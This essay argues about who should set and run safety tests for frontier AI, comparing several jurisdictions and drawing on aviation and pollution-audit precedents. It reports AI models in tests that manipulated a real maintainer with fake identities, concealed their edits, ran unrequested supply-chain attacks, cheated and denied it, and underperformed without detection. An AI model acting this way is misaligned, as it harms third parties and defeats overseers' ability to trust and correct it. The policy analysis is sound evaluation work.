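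SB 53 handles the "trust" part of "trust but verify" much better than the "verify" part. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state before the law passed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which it supports with the example of tobacco companies that misled the public about their products. ARI fears that without a strong requirement for outside checks, the state will catch only fairly egregious violations. This seems right, because an official who sees only a company's summary can't easily tell a careful test from a careless one. Whistleblowers and incident reports help, but incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Ziosi also thinks California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models.

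### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach, with closer supervision. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for violations after the first can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have given the state a standard of its own to apply, by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

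Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. This partly addresses ARI's complaint, because someone outside the company will examine the material behind the summary. But the audit only reviews compliance, so it won't raise a low threshold.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the approach of all three states, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Governor Newsom of California no longer seems satisfied with that approach. On 18 November 2026 he recommended that the state, not companies, set baseline standards and that developers be required to undergo independent testing during training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under his proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build better AI. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI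 Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes the package as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

These are proposals to a legislature that was due back on 7 December. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. If the plan passes, California will have to write the standards or find someone to write them, which SB 53 did not require.

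### China's question bank

Since 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the chatbot's security and file the details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains what to check. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing has an obvious reason to follow it.

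The state fixes how many questions a provider must have and what score it needs, and the provider supplies the questions. A technical document from February 2024, on which the national standard builds, set these minimums:

| Kind of question | Size of the bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
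| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model that refuses everything would fail the requirement in the third row. No European or American law states a pass mark this plainly.

A provider can still influence the result through the questions it writes. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of hard questions and 99% of easy ones. If half the questions are hard, the model scores 89.5% and just misses the pass mark. If the provider makes only 40% of them hard, the same model scores 91.4% and passes. The regulator can reduce this problem by asking its own questions, and local offices reportedly do so before accepting a filing.

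The examination also mostly tests the content a model produces. Its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, then covers discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. This makes it a safety test, not a capability test, and a model that is very good at breaking into networks could easily pass. The state clearly has the authority to require the examination, but that doesn't make its choice of risks a good one. People who want to criticise the government have good reason to object to the first category.

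### Australia's proposal

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate to require protections from companies that want to offer the most advanced models in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that this is a statement of policy, with no draft law and no starting date. Companies would have to manage serious risks, secure their models, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. They would also have to respond to new standards as the technology changed. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

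On the day of the announcement, the government also published a review, with 18 recommendations, of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. That may explain why the announcement is firmer about reporting incidents than about testing. The government hasn't decided which companies the law will cover, what an independent evaluation will involve or how to protect developers' secrets during one. It also hasn't said who will choose the tests. Even so, a duty to allow independent evaluation would go further than SB 53, which lets a developer refuse outsiders access to its models unless its framework promises it.

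### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most other countries have less leverage over testing, because no leading developer is based there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries as of July 2026, not including the United States or China. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. The count includes bills, strategies and guidance as well as laws, and only six of the provisions were legally binding.

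Self-assessment appears in 90 provisions and independent third-party assessment in 30, with some provisions counted in both because they offer a choice. Third parties are usually involved when a finished system is certified, not while the developer is building the model. Much of this outside checking comes from older rules. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, wants banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year as part of ordinary supplier management.

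The provisions give even less detail about what would count as failing. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions, but most of the provisions specify neither a benchmark nor a threshold. Only two provisions in the sample call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This is arguably the most useful measurement available for bioweapons risk.

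Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They say in their abstract that none does, but in their discussion of evaluation they count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a second such duty. The paper is a draft, and South Korea is best treated as an open question. Either way, such duties are very rare.

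Guidance can have force without being law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also sets testing requirements for AI that its government buys, and these bind any company that wants the contract. In Australia, the state of New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without the system resisting. Governments can set requirements as customers much more easily than they can regulate a developer on another continent.

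Eleven of the jurisdictions have some kind of government testing body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. If one of the others finds that a model is dangerous, it can publish a report, which the developer can lawfully ignore.

### Who does what in each system

The table shows who holds each of the four roles. In every system already in force, the developer chooses at least some of the tasks.

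| System | Setting | Running | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Independent experts wrote the Code; the developer chooses most tasks and thresholds; the AI Office chooses them in its own evaluations | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office or its experts under Article 92 | The developer first; the AI Office can disagree | The developer decides on release; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or fine |
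| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it wants them | The developer | The developer decides on release; the attorney general can seek penalties for broken promises |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a new state office's supervision | The developer decides on release; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer; from 2028 at the earliest, an auditor checks compliance | The developer decides on release |
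| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | The state fixes the risks, the number of questions and the pass marks; the provider writes the questions | The provider or an assessor it hires | The provider first; the regulator reviews the filing | The regulator can refuse the filing |
| Australia (proposal only) | Undecided | Independent evaluators, at least in part | Undecided | A new regulator, with penalties still to be set |

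## The case for outside bodies setting the tests

Under every law already in force, AI developers still choose at least some of their own tests. The case for giving an outside body the final say rests on five premises:

1. A company that gains from a pass has a reason to choose an easy test.
2. If a dangerous model passes, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the company.
3. Results have to be comparable between companies.
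4. An outside body can get the expertise and access it needs to set a good test.
5. An outside body will have weaker conflicts of interest than the company.

If all five hold, a legislature has good reason to have an outside body set the tests. Even then, no laboratory is entitled to appoint itself, because it needs a mandate however good its testing is.

### Do companies choose easy tests?

Developers can start selling a model once it passes, so they profit from easy tests. But they also have a lot to lose from releasing a dangerous model, and some have published bad results about their own models, which a company that only wanted a clean record wouldn't have done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, explains that the company had to strengthen its safeguards when it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model can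 deliberately underperform in a test without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring.

I think the premise holds, because it is about a company's incentives, not every decision it makes. Fear of a scandal encourages hard tests only if people would notice an easy one, and outsiders who see only a score usually can't tell how hard the test was. Tests can also be too easy without anyone being dishonest, because engineers who have spent two years on a product and believe it is safe may not think of the test it would fail.

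This is hard to check for AI because the companies' internal discussions are mostly private. There is better evidence from aviation, where official investigators have examined one manufacturer's records in detail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

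The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American airliners and certifies them, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer check compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. A certification plan describes how the manufacturer will show that part of the design meets the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 plans to Boeing. The FAA set the general requirements, but Boeing had a great deal of control over how to test against them.

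Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Its pilots tried this in a simulator, and the company concluded that crews would cope. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in September 2019 that the simulation had left out the sensor fault that could cause such an activation. In the accidents, that fault also set off several alarms, which made the emergency harder to handle than the simulator test, and the crews didn't react as Boeing had assumed.

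The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its final report a year later. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the simulator result and didn't tell the agency. The committee also described a financial motive, since Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

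An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

Some evidence also favours delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and recommended improving delegation instead of ending it. The FAA also made its own mistakes. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

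The simulator exercise may have been an honest mistake. But, roughly as the premise predicts, a company with a lot of money at stake made a mistake in its own favour, and several of the people who could have caught it were its employees. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before delegating certain work on critical systems. A regulator that tells AI developers only to "evaluate cyber risks" would likewise let them choose the assumptions that decide the result.

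### People with no say

Most people on the two flights had no influence over Boeing. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model could similarly hurt people who have never used the model, while the developer answers mainly to its owners and customers.

However, an outside body may not answer to those people either. Most of the passengers who died could not vote in American elections, so they had no more say over the FAA than over Boeing. Someone in Brazil cannot vote for the government that runs Britain's AISI, and a private research group does not answer to voters. Delaying a useful model can also hurt people who have no say in the delay.

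A public body at least answers to some of the people at risk, and a legislature can require it to publish its reasons and hear from the others at risk. This is a good reason to let a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, but a much weaker reason to let a private tester decide, however skilled. Public accountability matters little for who should write the test tasks, because a hacking exercise measures the same thing whether or not its author answers to a legislature.

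### Results that people can compare

The incident in AISI's July 2026 testing, which it disclosed in August, shows why comparable results are useful. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company could easily have made this comparison, because neither can normally get the other's model with its cyber filters off.

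These figures allow only a rough comparison. AISI misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, and the runs weren't independent because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. But even a rough comparison would have been impossible if each company had tested its own model on its own network.

A serious drawback of a single common test is that any danger it misses in one model it will probably miss in all of them. Developers may also train their models to pass it. The outside body can reduce both problems by keeping some tasks secret, replacing them often, and treating the common test as a minimum that developers supplement with their own tests. Setting only the pass mark isn't enough. China does that, but providers write their own questions, so a score of 90% can mean different things at different companies.

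### Who can write which test

Many of the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities work for its developer, which casts doubt on whether an outside body could write a good test at all. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), start from this problem and propose choosing the author separately for each test. They compare four approaches:

| Who writes the evaluation | Advantages | Drawbacks |
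|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent and secure; can use classified information | Expensive; does little to build up other testers |
| A government institute with hired experts | Adds specialist knowledge; can still use classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Independent groups with grants | Can experiment and repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
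| The AI company | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

They say there are nine criteria for choosing between these approaches but list only eight. Four are about the risk: how specialised the necessary knowledge is, whether it is classified, how urgently someone needs the test, and how much it matters that the test's author wants to prevent the harm. The other four are about the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it needs, and how easily someone else can verify that it works.

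Deciding who should write a test takes two steps. The first is to identify who could write it, given the knowledge, clearances, access and money required. The second is to choose the most suitable of those candidates, based on who would be quickest and who is independent enough for the risk in question. If a capable author has the wrong incentives, the choice also depends on whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work, and how long that would take.

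Testers need classified knowledge to recognise whether a model has given correct, detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Most company employees and grant-funded researchers can't write such a test because they lack the clearance. A government institute has the knowledge or can get it from other agencies, though it still needs extensive access to the model. It is also well suited to the work because it doesn't profit from the model's release. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government bodies should write this test themselves.

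They warn against applying that answer to all biological testing, because much of it needs no clearance, such as measuring whether a model helps a novice with laboratory methods that are already public. For this kind of testing, they would pay several independent groups to write tests, and might also require companies to write some that outsiders can verify.

A developer can write a test that examines a model's inner workings for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. An outside group can do so only if the developer or a law gives it the necessary access, perhaps by letting it work on the company's servers. The developer would probably also be faster, but it has a conflict of interest, so the choice of who writes the test depends on whether outsiders can verify it.

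Public bodies can at least partly check a company's test for deliberate underperformance. They could have someone train several models, some of them to underperform deliberately, and see whether the test identifies those models. AISI has already used a similar exercise to evaluate ten detection methods. Success wouldn't prove that the test can catch a model that learned to underperform by itself, but it would be much better evidence than the company's word. It would be sensible for the company to draft the test and for the public body to check it, approve it and set the threshold. If the test kept failing these trials, the public body should insist on access to the company's models and commission its own test.

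The premise about expertise holds if the outside body can commission tests and obtain access, but not if it has to write everything itself.

### What nine other industries do

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied how other high-risk industries divide up this work. They selected sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure and where innovation, measured by patents, was especially fast, then picked a typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine regimes. Eight were American: airliner certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

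Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risk was poorly understood, companies' claims were expensive to check, or the information was sensitive. They also did more in markets with a few large companies, where there was less to audit. Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts.

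For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require sensitive information or more access than ordinary users have. A private market under public supervision could handle simple benchmarks and most reviews of companies' governance and security.

In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies, private auditors and companies all help write the rules, and a public body judges the result. Stein and colleagues expect the same groups to help develop AI tests. Their comparison therefore supports giving a public body the final say more strongly than it supports having outsiders write every task.

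They also estimate how many people a public body would need. They divide the number of public staff doing such work in each industry by the industry's revenue, then multiply by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has 1,822 staff for about $63 billion in revenue, or 29 per billion, which gives about 720 for AI. Medical devices give about 160, and nuclear cybersecurity gives almost 1,700. They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people.

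The nuclear figure is the least reliable, because it comes from dividing 36 staff by a market of only about half a billion dollars. Revenue is also a strange guide, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, because the same five developers could double their sales without building any more models to test.

Stein and colleagues describe who does the work but don't measure whether it is effective. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA didn't understand MCAS. An agency can have a large staff but assign very few of them to oversee the most important manufacturer. Trager and Stein worked on both studies, so it isn't surprising that the studies largely agree.

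### Other people's conflicts of interest

Outside bodies have interests of their own. A private tester that depends on developers for business may go easy on them to keep it, so how testers are paid matters a great deal. A government institute may want to stay on good terms with a developer to get access to its next model, or its government may have a separate quarrel with the company, as the American government had with Anthropic in June. Testers may also prefer alarming results, which attract attention and funding.

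AISI had a conflict of interest when it investigated its own July incident. It was frank about the causes, acknowledging that it hadn't specifically told the agents not to use their internet access against real people, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. But it also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which others were better placed to judge. It said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

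The case for outside bodies assumes only that they have weaker conflicts of interest than developers do. A publicly funded institute usually meets that standard because it earns nothing when a model goes on sale. A private tester that the developer chooses and pays may not, so a legislature can't rely on a tester's claim to be independent.

### What outside tests found in 2026

If outside bodies set better tests, they should sometimes find things that developers missed or didn't report. The results AISI published in August and September 2026 are a fairly good check on this.

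In the most serious case from the July incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI said it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

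The developers' own reports described a different kind of failure. Anthropic scanned its test transcripts automatically, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found four incidents. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found no other cases as severe, but its review didn't cover AISI's tests. OpenAI learned from AISI about the two actions involving its model. The model had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and had put attack code on a server reachable from the internet.

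These results show that a different test can reveal behaviour that a developer's own testing hasn't. They don't suggest that either developer hid anything, because the runs took place on AISI's computers.

The September results are more directly comparable, because OpenAI and AISI each measured GPT-6 Astra against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September OpenAI reported that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures from OpenAI's launch announcement. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026)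 gives the rates, which AISI measured with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

| What the test measured | Who set it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half as many |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

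Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's tests, but on AISI's test it completed an unrequested attack more than four times as often. Both results could be right. Astra might respect boundaries more often than Sol in ordinary work but break them more often when a supply-chain attack offers a way to finish a hard task. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may complete more of the attacks it starts, in which case part of the increase reflects capability rather than a greater willingness to attack.

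OpenAI disclosed this kind of behaviour. Socket notes that the system card described outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, although the launch announcement left these evaluations out. On 9 September OpenAI also added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Still, someone who read only the announcement would have formed a much more favourable view than someone who read AISI's result.

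Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete a task as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted cheating at 12.6%.

These results are good evidence that outsiders think of tests that developers miss, or at least don't emphasise. They are weaker evidence that companies deliberately choose easy tests, because OpenAI might have been as surprised as anyone by how Astra behaved in AISI's simulation.

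### False assurance and goodwill

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think outside testing makes things worse. They argue mainly that a pass reassures the public and politicians even though no test can show that a model is safe. A pass from an outside body may be more reassuring than one from the company itself, so a weak outside test could do more damage than a weak internal one.

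Suppose there are 100 dangerous models, and developers' own checks would stop 30 of them, so 70 get released. If developers instead rely on a weak outside test that catches only 20, they release 80, which is worse than having no outside test. If they use the outside test and keep their own checks, and the two miss models independently, they release 56. So even a weak outside test can help, as long as passing it doesn't excuse developers from running their own checks. A legislature could write that condition into the testing requirement.

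Another complaint is that outside testing can misplace the burden of proof by implying that a developer may go ahead unless somebody else demonstrates a danger, even though the developer creates the risk. This is a fair criticism of many current arrangements, but an outside body could instead require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, and treat an inconclusive test as a failure.

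Outside testers' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to dismiss. A tester without legal powers needs the developer to provide the model, and may hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation it will need again. Irregular, a private firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, publicly thanked the company for the depth of evaluation it had allowed. Such thanks are ordinary courtesy, but they also show that the developer controls access. On 4 August, after incidents in tests run by AISI and Irregular, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI has good security reasons to do this, but it means the company being tested helps set the test conditions.

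Sceptics add that outside findings have rarely forced a company to hold back a model. The clearest exception is the American export order of June 2026, which officials said was based on the government's own evaluation, but that order was a poor example of fair procedure. The UK government says developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, which is useful but voluntary.

A legislature that wants to require testing needs people who know how to do it, and voluntary testers have been building up that knowledge. Their work is therefore useful even to sceptics who conclude that people should stop working on tests and campaign for binding laws. The sceptics' objection is a strong reason to give outside bodies a legal right of access, as the EU has done, but a much weaker reason to leave the tests to developers, who would then face neither a law nor an outside tester.

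### Setting a test and running it

An outside body can set a test without running it, though people often treat "outside testing" as one proposal. Most of the argument supports having outsiders set the tests. If a company writes an easy test, an outsider who runs it honestly will only confirm that the model passes an easy test. The company may be able to run a hard test well if an outside body sets it. American nuclear plants, for example, are allowed to supervise and grade their operators' written examinations under the regulator's criteria.

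Having outside organisations run the tests also carries risks. It gives more organisations access to powerful models, often with their filters off, and each of them can make mistakes. In one of Irregular's exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI's model was supposed to have no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it, and it broke into the real site. Companies have had similar accidents in their own tests, but there is little reason to add more places where they can happen unless doing so brings some benefit.

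If an outside body runs the tests, the company can't quietly hold back effort. A requirement can specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, but not how inventive the testers must be. Inventiveness matters a lot for capability tests and much less for a fixed set of questions that is scored automatically.

An outside body can partly address this by repeating a sample of the company's tests without notice. Suppose it repeats one test in five at random, and a repeat always reveals a lack of effort. A company that held back on four tests would have a 59% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). The outside body would run only a fifth of the tests, but it would need enough skilled testers to try harder than the company did.

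If a biological test depends on classified knowledge, the government has to run the test as well as set it, because the company's staff can't see the tasks or recognise a dangerous answer.

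## How an outside body could be chosen, paid and supervised

An outside body that depends on a developer for its next contract is not independent of that developer. A legislature that wants outside testing therefore has to decide who appoints the testers, who pays them, who writes the test, and who can remove testers who do bad work. The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from factories in India.

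### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, began requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who submitted inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the limits. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Some bought a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $210, though a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. At that price, the auditor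 probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly in textiles, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the rest in the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked like this:

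- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent experts went back to a random 20% of the audit visits, typically about six days later, and took the measurements again.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust) were between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. When the experts measured again, only 19% were in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for the auditors and 14% for the experts. The new auditors were much more honest, though they still reported too many narrow passes. 3ie, which funded the study, estimates that false reports of compliance fell by 80%.

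Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, organic pollution in their wastewater averaged about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with about 300 at the other plants. Reductions in other pollutants were somewhat smaller. Particulates averaged just under 200 parts per million, compared with more than 250 at the others, but this was still above the limit of 150.

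Duflo and colleagues also had the regulator's own inspectors visit some plants about three times a year instead of once or twice. The regulator cited those plants more than twice as often, but it didn't impose significantly more of the penalties that cost money, such as closure. Pollution fell by perhaps half as much as it did under the audit reform, and the true effect could have been zero. Accurate information seems to have little effect if nobody expects a serious penalty.

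In 2015 the regulator reformed its audit system and required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest is almost the same in AI. The Gujarat experiment also shows that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may do little if nobody checks the auditors' work. Several proposals for AI rely heavily on licences, so this is probably the experiment's most useful lesson for legislators.

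The plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit.

Measurement is harder for AI than for pollution. The law specified what Gujarat's auditors had to measure and the limits that applied, and an expert could sample the same pipe again a week later. If a second team of AI testers gets a model to do something the first team couldn't, the first team may have been lenient or less inventive. The supervisor could reduce this problem by keeping an unchanged copy of the model for the second team and giving both teams the same time and tools.

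The small number of qualified auditors is also a problem. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more willing auditors than the new system needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialist safety evaluation of advanced AI at the end of 2025, and some had financial ties to the developers. If only three firms can do a particular test and two of them already advise the developer, only one is left and random assignment is impossible. However, a supervisor with six or seven audits a year can check all of them instead of a 20% sample.

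The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The European Commission has the power to act on such reports about AI, but America's CAISI doesn't.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government chooses an outcome, such as a very low chance that a model helps anyone make a biological weapon, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Supporters expect private firms to hire better experts and update their tests faster than an agency can, and they expect competition to keep the quality of the firms' work high.

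Fathom, an American non-profit, has turned a related idea from the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers can choose whether to take part, whereas a regulatory market would require them to. Those that opt in get a label that customers trust and more certainty about their legal position. The IVOs write their own technical criteria for deciding whether a developer has achieved the outcomes set by the government.

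Legislators have taken up the idea in several forms, summarised in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. In August, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) still described it as a proposal.

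Connecticut has gone further and passed a broad AI act, in spring 2026, with a pilot scheme that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't protect it completely.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered developers more by shielding them from tort liability (lawsuits over harm they cause) if they met the standards of a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, but accounts conflict, and only the legislature's record can settle the question.

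*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, compares an IVO's work to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. That would be a real advance on state laws that only hold developers to their own frameworks. But the article discussed an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, and the risk management audits in Weil's account of the July bill sound closer to a review of paperwork. The comparison also leaves out an important difference, since Euro NCAP puts every car through the same programme, while five IVOs could write five different tests.

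### Shopping for a verifier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can look for a lenient one, so competition would reward lenient tests. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for the agency that would give them a good credit rating.

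The problem can arise without dishonesty. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of failing each IVO's test, and the results are independent. A developer that used one IVO would have a 20% chance of getting a pass. If it could go to all five of Connecticut's IVOs and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass would rise to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The true figure would be lower because real tests would often miss the same things. A law should still make developers disclose every IVO they approach and every result.

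Weil thinks a liability shield makes things worse because it gives a developer a reason to do only what earns the shield. A developer that can be sued has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost.

IVO supporters reply that the government would license the IVOs and take licences away from lenient ones. Weil answers that spotting a lenient IVO requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, it would have much less need for IVOs.

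I think Weil is only half right on this central point. Checking a verifier can be much easier than doing its job. A small government team could plant a dangerous ability in a model, send the model to all the IVOs, and see which ones found it. That takes skill, but not the staff needed to examine every product on the market. In Gujarat, a modest programme of repeat measurements, together with the changes to appointment and pay, made private auditors far more honest. Under the old system, the regulator could already revoke auditors' licences, but that didn't keep them honest. A bill that allows revocation but doesn't fund tests of the IVOs would probably fail in the same way.

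Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation while it worked for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Weil also argues that manufacturers benefit from a strict test because people who buy a toaster want one that won't burn their own house. AI customers would push less hard for a strict test when the danger is to other people.

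The Fortune article makes a similar comparison with company accounts, because public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do hire and pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong.

Fathom accepts some of this criticism. Its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that AI assurance has no equivalent of the independence rules in financial auditing, and that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that she works with the client to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Fathom's proposals include codes of conduct, shared standards and accreditors who check the evaluators. Accreditors would help if they tested evaluators' work rather than just reading their policies,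 but they wouldn't change who pays the evaluators.

A legislature could keep IVOs and fix much of the problem by assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy. This would remove some of the competition that supporters of IVOs value, but IVOs could still compete on accuracy, as Gujarat's auditors did in the second year.

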